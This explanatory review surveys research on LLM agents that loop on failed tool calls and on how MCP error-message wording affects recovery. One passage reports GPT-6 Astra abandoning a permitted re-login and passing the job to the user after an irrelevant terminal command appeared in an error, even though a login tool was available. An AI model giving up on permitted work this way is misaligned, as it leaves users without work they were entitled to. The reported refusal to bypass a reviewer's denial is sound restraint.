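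In one episode, the agent is looking for an order from April 2023 and has clicked element 1492 three times to change the page of the order history, but the page has no such element. A judge model, o4-mini, sorted each model's next move into three classes. The model might click 1492 again without noticing the repetition. It might write that the click has done nothing and try element 1488. Or it might click 1488 without mentioning the earlier clicks. Zhang and colleagues label this third response "incomplete" because the change could be a coincidence.

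In their example of an unacknowledged change, the model wrote that it was on page 2 and would go to page 1, although none of its clicks could have moved it. It stopped repeating the failed action but still assumed that the action had worked. This class matters because, if we only counted repeated actions, the model would appear to have learned from the failure.

An acknowledgement is better evidence that the model used the history, but it isn't proof. A model can mention a repetition and choose its action for another reason, or use the history without writing about it. The judge is also imperfect, agreeing with human labels on about 76% of a sample drawn from all the benchmark's tests.

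GPT-4o repeated the failed action in 35% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 33%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 23%. Size made little difference within the Qwen2.5 family, where the rate fell from 35% at 7 billion parameters to 31% at 72 billion. Each model also has an average score between 0 and 1. If changing the action without acknowledgement earns half a point, the scores imply that GPT-4o did this in about 17% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in about 5%, so most changes came with an acknowledgement.

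All these models date from 2024 and 2025. The rates come from episodes chosen because an agent had got stuck, so they are surely higher than in ordinary use. The test has no version without the three failed clicks, so it can't show whether the record of them made a fourth click more or less likely.

### Removing the record of one call

In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on CodeGym, a set of tasks that require many tool calls. For each of 300 histories, they sampled the next action eight times with the latest call and its result included and eight times with both removed. The model repeated the call in 3.3% of samples when the record was included and 48.8% when it was removed.

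This seems to contradict Gumaan's finding that a record makes the recorded call more likely, but differences between the two experiments could explain the conflict. Gumaan mostly inserted wrong calls that the model was unlikely to write. Chen and colleagues used calls that the model had just chosen, so removing the record often led it to choose them again, much as deletion did with Gumaan's free-running agent. Some of their calls had also succeeded, so the agent had no reason to repeat them. The result shows that an 8-billion-parameter model can use its history to avoid immediately repeating a call, but it doesn't show that the model learns from errors.

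Over a whole episode, the record was less effective at preventing repeated actions. Chen and colleagues counted a loop whenever the agent made a call it had made before and got the same result. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs with its full history, and in 57.3% when the harness replaced older steps with a summary. In a quarter of the summarised runs, the agent repeated a call that still appeared word for word in its context. Having the harness refuse repeated calls and return the earlier result did not reduce how often the agent proposed them. It proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks with the block, compared with 69.8% without it.

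Training can reduce looping, but this doesn't always help the agent finish its task. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to prefer the action that had eventually ended each loop. The share of summarised runs with a loop fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, but task success rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. For this model, loops were probably more a symptom of being stuck than a cause of failure. Success rose more for the larger Qwen3-32B, from 37.7% to 44.8%.

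Gemini 3.1 Pro looped the least of the three Gemini models run with full histories. Its loop rate was 2.9 times as high in runs with summaries, which suggests that a strong model also relies on the record. But among runs with summaries, the comparison included only those long enough to need one, and longer runs give an agent more chances to loop.

### Loop rates and model size

*TIDE* (2026), a framework for diagnosing agents, uses a stricter definition of a loop. It tracks the state of the environment, such as the position of the blocks in a stacking puzzle. A cycle is a series of actions that returns the environment to an earlier state, or a single action that leaves it unchanged. If the agent immediately goes through the same cycle again, the second pass counts as a loop. The loop ratio is then

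$$LR = \frac{\text{actions spent repeating the previous cycle}}{\text{all actions}}$$

Suppose an agent takes 20 actions and tries the same locked door four times in a row. The first try is a cycle and the other three are loops, so the ratio is 3/20, or 15%. If the agent does something else between tries, the ratio may not count any of them. The measure therefore detects agents stuck on one action but can miss those that return to a failed action later.

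| Loop ratio (%) | WebShop | FrozenLake | BlocksWorld | Sudoku | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 36.7 | 32.0 | 15.8 | 22.5 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 5.7 | 37.7 | 1.0 | 4.2 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.1 | 5.4 | 3.2 | 14.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.6 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 9.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
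| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

*TIDE* concludes that larger models in a family consistently loop less. The table mostly supports this, but in FrozenLake, a grid puzzle, the share of actions in loops rose with size in both the Qwen3 and Llama families. Even gpt-oss-120b, a large model, had over 9% of its actions in loops in two environments. Reasoning before each action had mixed effects. The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B looped much less than the ordinary version in FrozenLake (9.8% against 32.0%) but more in Sudoku (34.3% against 22.5%).

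The strongest models have near-zero loop ratios partly because they usually succeed. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved every BlocksWorld and FrozenLake task, so it had little opportunity to get stuck. WebShop, a simulated online shop, is more informative because the models often failed there. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only 43% of tasks and DeepSeek-V3.2 only 41%, yet both had loop ratios of 0.0%. These models can evidently fail without repeating themselves, but some WebShop failures may come from buying the wrong product, which doesn't test how an agent responds to a blocked action.

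### Noticing a loop without escaping it

*LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues, 2026) found much more looping in strong models, but it defined looping much more broadly. Its agents must get from one Wikipedia page to another by following links, in at most 30 steps. The prompt lists the pages visited so far, and any second visit to a page counts as a loop, even though going back to a well-connected page to take a different link can be sensible. The task also has no error messages, so the agent has to infer from its list of visited pages that a route isn't working.

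Gemini 3 Pro looped in 13% of easy games and won 62% of the games in which it looped. In hard games, where the shortest route was seven or eight links, it looped 86% of the time and won 10% of the games in which it did. It won every hard game in which it didn't loop. Claude Opus 4.5 looped in 92% of hard games. Ziomek and colleagues report its success rate after a loop as 1% in one place and 12% in another, but only the higher figure is compatible with its overall success rate of 18%.

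Avoiding loops and recovering from them are partly separate abilities. Kimi K2 and Llama 3.3 70B both looped in 73% of medium games, but Kimi K2 won 29% of those games and Llama won 17%.

Ziomek and colleagues also read the reasoning from 18 games by each of Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. In nearly all the games with loops, the models wrote that they were revisiting a page, but in many cases they kept alternating between the same pages. This weakens the case for treating acknowledgement as a sign that an agent has adapted. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, the agent could earn full marks by acknowledging the repetition and clicking something else once, but in a long game the new action may lead straight back to the same place.

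One of Gemini 3's games shows both outcomes. At steps 9 and 15, the model was on the page "Parthenon" and chose "Athens", giving almost the same argument both times. When it returned to "Parthenon" at step 26, it wrote that Athens had been leading it in circles, chose "Ephesus" and went on to win. The prompt included the pages it had visited but not its earlier reasoning, so the model had to work out each time why Athens was a bad choice.

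### The cost of keeping failures in the transcript

A record of failures can also hurt an agent without making it repeat the failed actions exactly. Wang and colleagues measured the total effect on task success in their insertion experiment with Qwen3-8B in ALFWorld, using neutral text of equal length as the control.

| Turns inserted | When | Change with failed actions (points) | Change with neutral text (points) | Extra cost of failures (points) |
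|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A quarter through | −4.7 | −0.9 | 3.8 |
| 2 | A quarter through | −5.7 | −3.8 | 1.9 |
| 3 | A quarter through | −8.2 | −5.6 | 2.6 |
| 1 | Halfway | −4.3 | −2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2 | Halfway | −6.0 | −3.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | Halfway | −8.8 | −5.9 | 2.9 |

The extra loss doesn't grow steadily with the number of failures. With three turns, neutral text alone accounts for about two thirds of the loss. Two more runs of the quarter-way tests gave almost identical results, but they used the same tasks, so they don't show how much the effect would vary with different tasks.

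These effects are much smaller than the raw association. In ordinary runs, success was 33 points lower when errors filled at least 40% of the history than when there were none. Task difficulty explains part of this gap, but probably more of it arises because Wang and colleagues measured the share of error text at the end of each run. A successful run stops, while a stuck agent can add another error on every turn until it reaches the limit of 20, so a large share of error text is partly a result of failing.

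The controlled experiment also leaves out the harm from losing turns. Three ordinary failed actions use up 15% of the agent's turns, but the experiment inserted failures without reducing the number of actions the agent had left. The 1.9 to 3.8 points therefore measure only the harm from reading about the failures.

Because the experiment measured task success, it can't show whether the agent copied the failed actions or was just distracted by them. The inserted actions were also invalid, and the agent probably learned little from them. A failure that ruled out a plausible route might help more than it hurt.

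Larger models show the same raw association between errors and failed runs. GPT-5.1 completed 80.5% of the ALFWorld runs that had no errors and 33.3% of those with at least one. The figures were 78.1% and 27.8% for Claude Sonnet 4, and 60.2% and 42.9% for Gemini 3 Flash. Wang and colleagues inserted no failures into these models' transcripts, so these gaps don't show how much the error text itself mattered.

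### Errors carried into later episodes

Some agents also store lessons from finished tasks and read them before new ones. A wrong lesson can lead to a wrong action, and the agent may later derive the same lesson from the record of that action. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) looked for errors that reproduce themselves like this in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. They flagged a stored lesson if tasks that used it succeeded less often than tasks that didn't. In most of six settings, new lessons were more likely to be flagged if they came from runs exposed to a flagged lesson, and the largest gap was 55 percentage points. But the flagged lessons may just be the ones agents retrieve on harder tasks, and the flags don't establish that the old and new lessons contain the same error. The results also concern errors carried from one episode to another, so they don't bear directly on whether an agent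 repeats a failed action within an episode.

Storing lessons reduced success. Llama-4-Scout completed 54.7% of ALFWorld tasks when it discarded each lesson after use and 26.7% when it kept them. Success fell less for the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next, from 96.0% to 92.7%. Reproduced errors or irrelevant advice could explain these results.

### Frontier models in 2026

Recent benchmarks tend to measure whether frontier models recover from errors, not how often they repeat a failed action. In *LEAF* (2026), language models controlled robots on 120 tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 50.0% of first attempts and repaired an error along the way in 87% of those successes. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 47.5% of first attempts and repaired an error in 68% of those successes.

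These percentages leave out the errors that ended in failure. If every failed first attempt contained an error, GPT-6 Astra repaired its errors in about 46% of the attempts that had any, and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 38%. Even then, both models often changed course successfully after an error. The figures don't measure how many times the models tried the failed action before changing course, or whether they used the details of the feedback.

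A model that completes more tasks doesn't necessarily recover better from its mistakes. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) tested eleven models that operate graphical interfaces. GPT-5.6 Sol completed the most tasks, about 64%, but had the lowest recovery score. The recovery scores aren't entirely comparable, because a strong model makes fewer mistakes and those it does make may be harder to undo.

Loops are hard to count automatically in strong models. *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark of phone agents, flagged three or more nearly identical actions in a row as a loop. This rule worked for the open model Qwen3.5, where it flagged half of the failures in one mode, including a run with 38 identical swipes. For frontier models, it also flagged harmless scrolling, so the benchmark gives no loop rate for them.

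Capable models can still get badly stuck. In *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office agents, GLM-5 made the same failing call 137 times. Each time, the tool returned "Action send requires a target", which named the missing argument, but the model never supplied it. Claude Opus 4.6 ended a run of 179 steps with 27 empty terminal calls. *ClawsBench* reports such loops at every level of capability, but doesn't give their frequency.

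*Claw-Eval* (2026) classified 648 cases in which a model had failed a task in all three attempts. In 8.2% of them, the main problem was a tool error that the agent never resolved. That category includes agents that tried different repairs as well as agents that kept making the same call, so exact repetition must account for a smaller share of the failures.

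## Six error texts for the same failed tool call

Benchmarks of frontier models count how often agents recover from errors, but they can't isolate the effect of the error message, because the message usually changes with the failure. To separate the two, Xu and Wu saved an agent's state at the moment a tool call failed, then ran the agent from that point with each of six error texts. For one type of failure, the recovery rate ranged from 5% to 88% depending on the text, but the text made almost no difference for four other types.

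### Error messages written for people

The experiment concerns error messages in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), where programs called servers offer tools to a model. The MCP specification's section on tool calls, *Tools* (2026), describes errors during a call as "actionable feedback" that a model can use to correct itself and retry.

The protocol gives a server few other ways to pass on this information. Mehan (2026), in *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, points out that an ordinary failed result has no standard field for the cause, the repair, how long to wait or whether repeating the call is safe. Mehan provoked 21 failures on ten public servers. The error text revealed the cause in 19 of them, but software that didn't interpret the text couldn't identify a specific cause in any. No text stated when to retry or whether repeating the call was safe. Mehan avoided provoking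 rate limits and outages, where that information matters most.

Xu and Wu collected 3,001 error messages from the source code of 150 widely used MCP servers, up to 30 from each. Nearly every message gave a cause, and 949 also suggested a next step. Half of these steps (477) were right only for some callers, depending on things the server couldn't detect, such as whether the caller had a terminal. OpenAI's Codex agents classified the messages, and Xu and Wu report no human check of the results.

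The mismatch was worst for login errors. Of 67 suggested steps, 62 required running a terminal command, changing a configuration or visiting a web page. A human developer can do all of these, but an agent with only the server's tools can't. For rate limits, which cap the number of calls in a given period, 20 of 30 steps amounted to waiting and retrying, and none named the call to repeat.

In most of the 62 login cases, an agent with only the server's tools would be right to stop. Only 12 cases, from five servers, involved a server with a tool that could make the repair. The experiment recreates the situation in these 12 cases, so it doesn't measure how much such messages hinder agents across MCP as a whole.

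### The saved failures and the six texts

The tasks came from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark in which models use simulated services to manage files, place orders, open support tickets and so on. Each task has a reference solution, a list of correct calls. Xu and Wu replayed this solution up to a chosen call, replaced that call with one that failed, and saved the state of every service. They made 168 of these starting points, 24 for each of seven types of failure.

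In four types, the fault was visible in the failed call. The call had a value in the wrong format (such as "40 gallons" where the tool needed a number), lacked a required argument, went to the wrong tool, or contained an identifier like `missing_resource` instead of the resource named in the task. In the other three types, the call was fine, but the login had expired, the service had reached its rate limit, or the service refused permission to use that one tool.

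The six error texts below are for the same expired login. The agent had logged in earlier in the conversation, but the session then expired, and nothing in the transcript showed this.

| Condition | Text that the agent received |
|---|---|
| Generic notice | "Operation failed." |
| Cause | "create_ticket rejected the call: no authenticated session exists." |
| Correct step, general | The cause, then "Please re-authorize to continue." |
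| Correct step, specific | The cause, then "Call ticket_login first." |
| Wrong step, possible | The cause, then "Call close_ticket first." |
| Wrong step, impossible | The cause, then "Please run: reddit-mcp-buddy --auth" |

The experiment tested five OpenAI models: the older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and three GPT-6 models, which from smallest to largest are Luna, Sol and Astra. All of them used high reasoning effort. Each model ran three times with each text from each starting point, for a total of 15,120 trials. The agent could make up to eight more calls, using only the tools in the task. It had no terminal, browser or clock. A trial counted as a recovery if, at the end of the agent's turn, every service was in the state the reference solution would have produced.

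Xu and Wu stated a true cause in every text except the generic notice. The experiment therefore tests whether agents benefit from a correct diagnosis, but not whether they would act on a false one.

### Faults the agent can see in its own call

The table gives the percentage of trials that ended in recovery, averaged over the five models. Each figure covers 360 trials.

| Failure | Generic notice | Cause | Correct step, general | Correct step, specific | Wrong step, possible | Wrong step, impossible |
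|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing resource | 98 | 98 | 97 | 97 | 99 | 98 |
| Missing required field | 86 | 88 | 88 | 88 | 87 | 86 |
| Wrong unit or format | 83 | 79 | 82 | 82 | 81 | 81 |
| Wrong tool | 80 | 81 | 82 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| Expired login | 61 | 82 | 84 | 84 | 81 | 45 |
| Rate limit | 59 | 5 | 6 | 88 | 66 | 8 |
| Missing permission | 0 | 0 | 28 | 53 | 0 | 0 |

When the fault was visible in the call, the recovery rate with every error text was within four points of the rate with "Operation failed." The agent didn't need an explanation because it could fix the call by comparing it with the tool's description and the user's request. The similar rates therefore don't show that agents ignored the explanations.

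These results also limit how far Gumaan's findings on copying extend. Both experiments inserted mistakes that the model hadn't made. Gumaan's small models became more likely to repeat the failed call, whereas these much larger models corrected at least 80% of such calls after even a minimal error notice. Copying might still affect the probabilities of individual strings, but it didn't often stop these models from correcting the call.

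Wrong advice was harmless here too. A recovery counted only if the final state matched the reference exactly, so the agents can't often have taken a wrong step that left a lasting change. When the call already contained enough evidence about the fault, they evidently didn't just obey whatever instruction followed.

The inserted faults were easy to spot, however. In the missing-resource scenarios, the call contained either `missing_resource` or the number −999999. A path to a moved file looks normal, so that kind of missing resource would belong with the hidden faults. A fault can also be hard to find when it is in the agent's own text, such as a long program. That may be why coding agents repair fewer programs when type-error messages lose detail, a result that Xu and Wu cite.

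### What the cause of a hidden fault adds

For expired logins, stating the cause raised recovery from 61% to 82%. Naming the login tool as well raised it only to 84%, so these models could usually work out from the cause that they should log in again. Naming the tool did reduce the average number of calls, from 3.25 to 2.89.

Telling agents the cause of the error may help by more than the measured 21 points. Xu and Wu controlled only the text of the first error and don't report what an agent read if it repeated the call while still logged out. If the simulated service then returned its own login error, some agents in the generic condition learned the cause one step later.

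Comparing expired logins with rate limits gives better evidence that the agents used the meaning of the message. In both cases, the failed call looked correct. With the generic notice, recovery was almost the same, at 61% and 59%. Stating the true cause raised recovery to 82% for expired logins and lowered it to 5% for rate limits. The tasks also differed, so the message may not account for the whole gap. But a fixed response to any failure can't explain such large changes in opposite directions, and both changes are what we would expect if agents read the messages and logged in again after a session expired but stopped calling when they hit a rate limit.

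Much smaller models may need the next step spelled out. Mehan asked two of them to choose a type of response to each of the 21 failures, such as fixing the request or logging in, and repeated this five times, for 105 decisions per model with each version of the error. Llama 3.2, with 3.2 billion parameters, chose the preferred response 42 times from the original error, 39 times when the error also had a code for its cause, and all 105 times when the text included a sentence with the preferred response. For Qwen 3.5, with 0.8 billion parameters, the figures were 6, 5 and 30. The code added little because most of the original errors already contained the cause in words, and the sentence gave away the answer. The models also only had to name a type of response, not make the repair.

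### A true cause that lowered recovery

The agents recovered from a rate limit 59% of the time when the error message was "Operation failed." and 5% of the time when it gave the true cause. Xu and Wu didn't enforce a wait, so the same call succeeded as soon as an agent repeated it. This row of the table therefore mostly measures how often the agents tried again. Most gave up after reading about a rate limit, because a rate limit normally means that another call will fail too.

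GitHub's real advice for this error is "Wait before retrying." The advice is correct, but the agents had no way to wait. They made an average of 0.37 further calls and recovered in 6% of trials. When the text named the call, as in "Wait a few seconds and call place_order again", they made an average of 1.42 further calls and recovered in 88%. Xu and Wu write that the agents followed the step they were given. That isn't quite true of this condition, which had the highest recovery, because the agents repeated the call but still couldn't wait first.

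Recovery depends on what the agent does, so the total variation distance between behaviour under two error texts is at least the gap between their recovery rates. The gap is 83 points between the text with the cause alone and the text with the cause and the named call, so the average distance between the agents' complete sequences of actions is at least 0.83. For the faults that agents could see in their own calls, this lower bound is close to zero, but the true distance might be larger because agents can reach the same result in different ways.

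Error texts that suggested a step naming the wrong tool produced 66% recovery, far more than texts that gave only the cause. Xu and Wu conclude that an instruction to make some call is what matters. The wording may also have helped. In their expired-login example, the wrong step was "Call close_ticket first." If the rate-limit version had the same form, "first" implied that the agent should repeat the original call afterwards. An agent that called the wrong tool and got a normal result would also have learned that the service was accepting calls again. Xu and Wu recorded whether agents called the wrong tool but give no figures, so it isn't clear which explanation is right. The agents that recovered can't have made any lasting change with the wrong tool, because their final state had to match the reference.

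The generic notice did well because the rate limit disappeared at once, so this result doesn't show that servers should hide rate limits from agents. Suppose a real service enforced its wait, and only one in ten immediate retries succeeded. If the agents that recovered in the experiment each retried once, recovery with the generic notice would fall from 59% to about 6%. Repeated calls can also make an overloaded service worse, which, as Mehan notes, is why engineers limit automatic retries. In these scenarios a retry couldn't duplicate an order, because the service had rejected the call before doing anything, but an agent that read only "Operation failed." couldn't know that.

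### When stopping is the right response

In the permission scenarios, the agent was still logged in, but the service refused one tool until the agent logged in again. Agents had little chance of guessing this, since logging in again to the same account doesn't normally give a user new rights. No agent recovered with the generic notice or with the cause alone. Adding the message "Please re-authorize to continue." raised recovery to 28%, and naming the login tool raised it to 53%.

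That general instruction had a very different result after an expired login, where 84% of trials ended in recovery. An agent that obeyed only the last sentence of the message should have logged in about equally often in both cases, so the agents evidently interpreted the instruction together with the stated cause. "Re-authorize" plainly means logging in when the login has expired, but after a refused permission it could also mean that the user or an administrator has to grant access, which the agent can't do itself.

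Xu and Wu accept that stopping is a reasonable response to a rate limit or a missing permission when the agent knows only the cause. They note that the HTTP standards support the same reading of the corresponding error codes. Woo and colleagues would also count stopping after a permission refusal as correct. The zeros in the permission row are therefore poor evidence that the agents failed to understand the message. They may show only that the agents didn't guess an unusual property of the simulated service.

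Other developers build systems assuming that an agent will stop and ask. *AC4A* (2026), an access-control system for agents, treats denied access as a normal event, and in one of its modes the agent then asks the user for the missing permission. Lian, Tsai and colleagues found in *From Denial to Detour* (2026) that agents largely distinguish a stated policy denial from a technical fault when they get no hint about what to do next.

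OpenAI presents this kind of restraint as an improvement. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model never tried to get around a denial by the automatic reviewer in the coding tool Codex, even when it could have and had no other way to finish the task.

Stopping after an expired login is harder to defend. The agent had already used the credentials in the same conversation, it had a tool for logging in, and nobody had refused it anything. Logging in again was within the scope of the task. But even here, the scoring exaggerates the harm of stopping. Xu and Wu judged recovery at the end of one turn, so an agent that asked for approval failed, even if the user could have replied "go ahead" and seen the task finished a moment later. Stopping to ask matters much more when an agent works overnight with nobody watching than it does in a chat.

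### A command the agent cannot run

When Xu and Wu added the terminal command to an error message that gave the cause, an expired login, recovery fell from 82% to 45%. The login tool was still available, and the same models usually found it when the message gave only the cause. The term "literal compliance" describes this result, in which many agents gave up when they couldn't carry out the suggested step.

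The effect was largest in GPT-6 Astra, which recovered in 6% of trials with the command and 75% without it. With the command, it made an average of 0.60 further calls. It made no repair in 68 trials, and in 48 of these its closing message passed the job to the user by asking for a new sign-in or connection, explaining that the service needed authentication, or mentioning the command.

The agent may have written these final messages because it took the error text literally, or because it inferred something about how the service works. Developers usually put a terminal command in a login error because people have to log in from a terminal. The agent might therefore have concluded that its own login tool was unlikely to work, or that logging in was the user's job. If so, it used the message to infer the cause of the error and the possible fixes, but reached a wrong answer. It should still have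 tried the tool, since one failed login would have done little harm.

A message with both the command and the name of the login tool could help separate these explanations. If GPT-6 Astra still stopped, it would be hard to argue that it had simply doubted the tool. Xu and Wu tested the two steps only in separate messages.

The instruction was irrelevant as well as impossible to follow, because its command belonged to a server for Reddit and the failed call in the example belonged to a ticket service. Xu and Wu had taken the wording from a real error in their survey. A command that fit the service would be more believable, so it could well stop more agents.

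Unlike the impossible command, the instruction to call `close_ticket` did no measurable harm, and recovery was 81%. An agent that followed it would probably have quickly learned that the call didn't help, and could still have tried logging in. The agents did much worse with advice they had no way to try than with wrong advice they could test.

### Deleting the suggested step

Agent developers usually can't change the error messages that other people's servers send, but they can edit them before the model reads them. Xu and Wu wrote a short prompt instructing a model to delete every sentence about what to do next and keep every sentence about what went wrong. They tested it with GPT-6 Luna on the 96 expired-login texts that contained a suggested step. In every case, only the original statement of the cause remained.

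Recovery in the terminal-command scenarios then rose from 45% to 82%, the same as when the error text gave only the cause. The two rates had to match, apart from random variation, because the agents were now reading identical text. The test therefore shows only that a cheap model can find and delete the harmful sentence. Deleting a correct step from the other texts lowered recovery by less than two percentage points.

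Real messages were harder to edit cleanly. Xu and Wu found 764 messages in their survey whose step could be separated from the cause. The filter removed the step from 752 of them, but left the rest of the wording unchanged in only 548. Xu and Wu don't report whether the filter's other edits lost anything important.

If the filter removed the specific correct step, the agent would be left with only the cause, and recovery would fall from 88% to about 5% after a rate limit and from 53% to zero after a missing permission. Xu and Wu recommend the filter only for login errors. They advise server developers to name one of the server's own tools in the suggested step, because every caller can use those tools. Naming one worked at least as well as any other text for all three hidden faults.

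### Does the loss grow with capability?

Xu and Wu report that the loss from the terminal command grew from 18 points for GPT-5.5 to 69 points for GPT-6 Astra, and their title presents this as a pattern among the most capable agents. The filtered text was identical to the cause alone, so the trials with the filter measure that condition a second time and allow a check on the pattern. The table gives recovery percentages for expired logins and the loss calculated from each measurement.

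| Model | With the command | Cause alone | Cause left by the filter | Loss from cause alone | Loss from filtered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58 | 76 | 86 | 18 | 28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57 | 92 | 89 | 35 | 32 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 46 | 85 | 76 | 39 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 | 75 | 75 | 69 | 69 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 57 | 83 | 85 | 26 | 28 |

Results for the same model with the same text differed by up to ten points. With the second measurement, the steady growth across models disappears. Four of the five models lose about 30 points, and GPT-6 Astra loses 69. GPT-6 Astra's loss is far too large to be noise, since the 95% interval for the difference between its loss and GPT-5.5's runs from 29 to 72 points. But one model that differs from the rest is much weaker evidence for a trend with capability than steady growth would be.

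The rate-limit results don't follow the proposed pattern either. When the error text included "Wait before retrying.", GPT-6 Astra recovered most often, in 11% of trials, and the small GPT-6 Luna least often, in 1%. All five models nearly always stopped, so their recovery rates could not differ much.

Xu and Wu's explanation is that newer models give more weight to written instructions and hand work back to the user sooner. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* supports both parts for GPT-6 Astra, describing it as more sensitive to instructions in the files it reads and more likely to ask a question where earlier models would have made an assumption. The guide recommends prompting the model to keep working until the task is finished. It would have been useful to test whether that prompt also stops the model from giving up after the terminal command, but Xu and Wu tested only changes to the error text.

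They also cite two Anthropic guides, which are less relevant. *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that detailed instructions written for earlier models can lower the quality of the newer model's work. *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* describes a tendency to announce the next step, or ask permission for it, instead of taking it. Neither guide connects this behaviour to advice in error messages, and the experiment included no Claude models.

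Research on another company's models partly supports this. *The Curse of Helpfulness (2026)* found that larger Qwen3 models were more easily misled by harmless text that looked like an instruction, but this trend was consistent only when the models answered without a reasoning phase. With reasoning, the effect of size was uneven, and some of the larger models became better at telling such text from their real instructions. All of Xu and Wu's models reasoned before acting, so the Qwen3 trend doesn't show that other companies' larger models would respond to the terminal command as GPT-6 Astra did.

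## The same error text in different places, and the effect of added advice

Xu and Wu changed the wording of an error but always put it in the usual place, the result of the failed call. Woo and colleagues instead kept the error the same and changed where it appeared, whether advice came with it, and whether the failed call stayed in the transcript. After a temporary fault, one model never repeated its call when the error was in the usual place and always repeated it when the error was somewhere else.

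### Kinds of error and ways to deliver them

The table lists the kinds of error that Woo and colleagues distinguish. They wrote a standard sentence of advice for each kind except the ambiguous one.

| Kind of error | Example | Correct next action | Gist of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary | Dropped connection, rate limit | Repeat the same call | A retry should work |
| Fixable | Empty value in a required field | Call again with the corrected value | Change what the error names and call again |
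| Unrecoverable | Permission denied | Stop and tell the user | No further call will help, so tell the user |
| Ambiguous | Missing file | Depends on the situation | None |

The controlled scenarios used tools that only read data, so a retry could do no harm.

The main experiment compared five delivery conditions. Three add a note that restates the failed call and its error. A note with advice, shown here with invented details, would be: "Note from the tool runtime: the last attempt called flight_status with flight=KX204 and it failed with: Service Unavailable. This is a temporary failure. Retrying the same call is expected to succeed."

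| Condition | Failed call and its result | Added text | Position of the added text |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Kept | None | – |
| C1 | Kept | Advice | End of the tool's error message |
| C2 | Removed | Note and advice | End of the user's request |
| C3 | Kept | Note and advice | New user turn after the failure |
| C4 | Removed | Note and advice | New user turn |

A user turn is a message that normally holds a person's words, but here the software writes it. The added text is identical in C2, C3 and C4, so any difference between them comes from where the note appears or whether the failed call is present. C1 has no note, so it differs from C3 in the amount of text as well as its position.

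### The same error in two places

An earlier experiment with six models included a version of C2 without the advice. This version is the best test of whether models understand errors, because the model reads only the call and the error. The table shows the percentage of correct next actions in this version and in C0, with each figure based on 60 conversations.

| Model | Temporary, C0 | Temporary, note | Fixable, C0 | Fixable, note | Unrecoverable, C0 | Unrecoverable, note |
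|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37 | 100 | 48 | 100 | 100 | 30 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 100 | 2 | 95 | 100 | 60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98 | 100 | 98 | 92 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12 | 95 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30 | 100 | 13 | 100 | 100 | 93 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 33 | 100 | 38 | 87 | 100 | 100 |

With the error in its usual place, five of the six models repeated the call after a temporary fault in at most 37% of cases. Qwen3-8B seems to have stopped by default in C0, since it almost never made the correct further call and always stopped when stopping was right. Llama-3.1-8B nearly always called again, but it also supplied the corrected value in 98% of fixable cases, so it must have used at least that part of the error.

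Moving the error to a note changed most of these results. For Qwen3-8B after a temporary fault, the total variation distance between the two conditions is 1, the maximum, although the note added no information about the cause. With the note, Gemma 4 12B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B chose the correct action at least 87% of the time for all three kinds of error. These models could evidently distinguish the errors without advice, but often didn't act on the difference when the error was in the tool result. Testing only that usual position would have badly underestimated them.

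Part of the improvement came from models calling tools more readily. With the note, Qwen2.5-7B always repeated the call after a temporary fault, but it also failed to stop after 70% of unrecoverable errors. The good results also don't prove that the models estimated causes, because the messages for fixable errors name the value to change, and a model can get these right by following the text literally.

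The advice states the desired action, so following it requires even less diagnosis, but some models still didn't follow it reliably. When the tool's error message ended with the advice for a temporary fault, Qwen3-8B repeated the call in only 8% of cases and Gemma 4 12B in 23%. When advice for a fixable error appeared in the same place, Qwen3-8B corrected every call. The difference may be due to wording, since the advice for fixable errors is an instruction to call again, while the advice for temporary ones is only a prediction that a retry would succeed.

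### Why Llama models kept calling after an unrecoverable error

Removing the failed call and its result had a serious side effect in two Llama models. After an unrecoverable error, Llama-3.3-70B stopped in 95% of cases with C0 and 100% with C3, but only 2% with C2, even though C2 included a note stating plainly that no further call would help.

Llama-3.1-8B rarely stopped even with C0. In follow-up tests, Woo and colleagues added the instruction "Do not call any tool again," but the model still called a tool in all 60 cases. It stopped in 59 of 60 cases when a new user message followed the failed call, and in 58 of 60 when the transcript contained three failed calls. It never stopped with C4, which had the new message without the failed call.

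With C3, this model repeated the call after 82% of temporary errors and stopped after 98% of unrecoverable ones, so its behaviour depended strongly on the words and not only on the structure of the transcript. With C2, the same difference in wording had no effect, and the model called again after every error of both kinds.

This complicates the advice developers might take from Gumaan, whose tiny models repeated themselves less when a description replaced the failed call. C2 makes a similar replacement, although its note also quotes the call's arguments. Keeping or removing the failed call made little difference for most of the 13 larger models, which had between 3 and 70 billion parameters. With all 13 included, C3 beat C2 by 3.9 points in the smaller-model group and 5.3 in the larger-model group. Without Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, the differences were −0.1 and −0.2 points.

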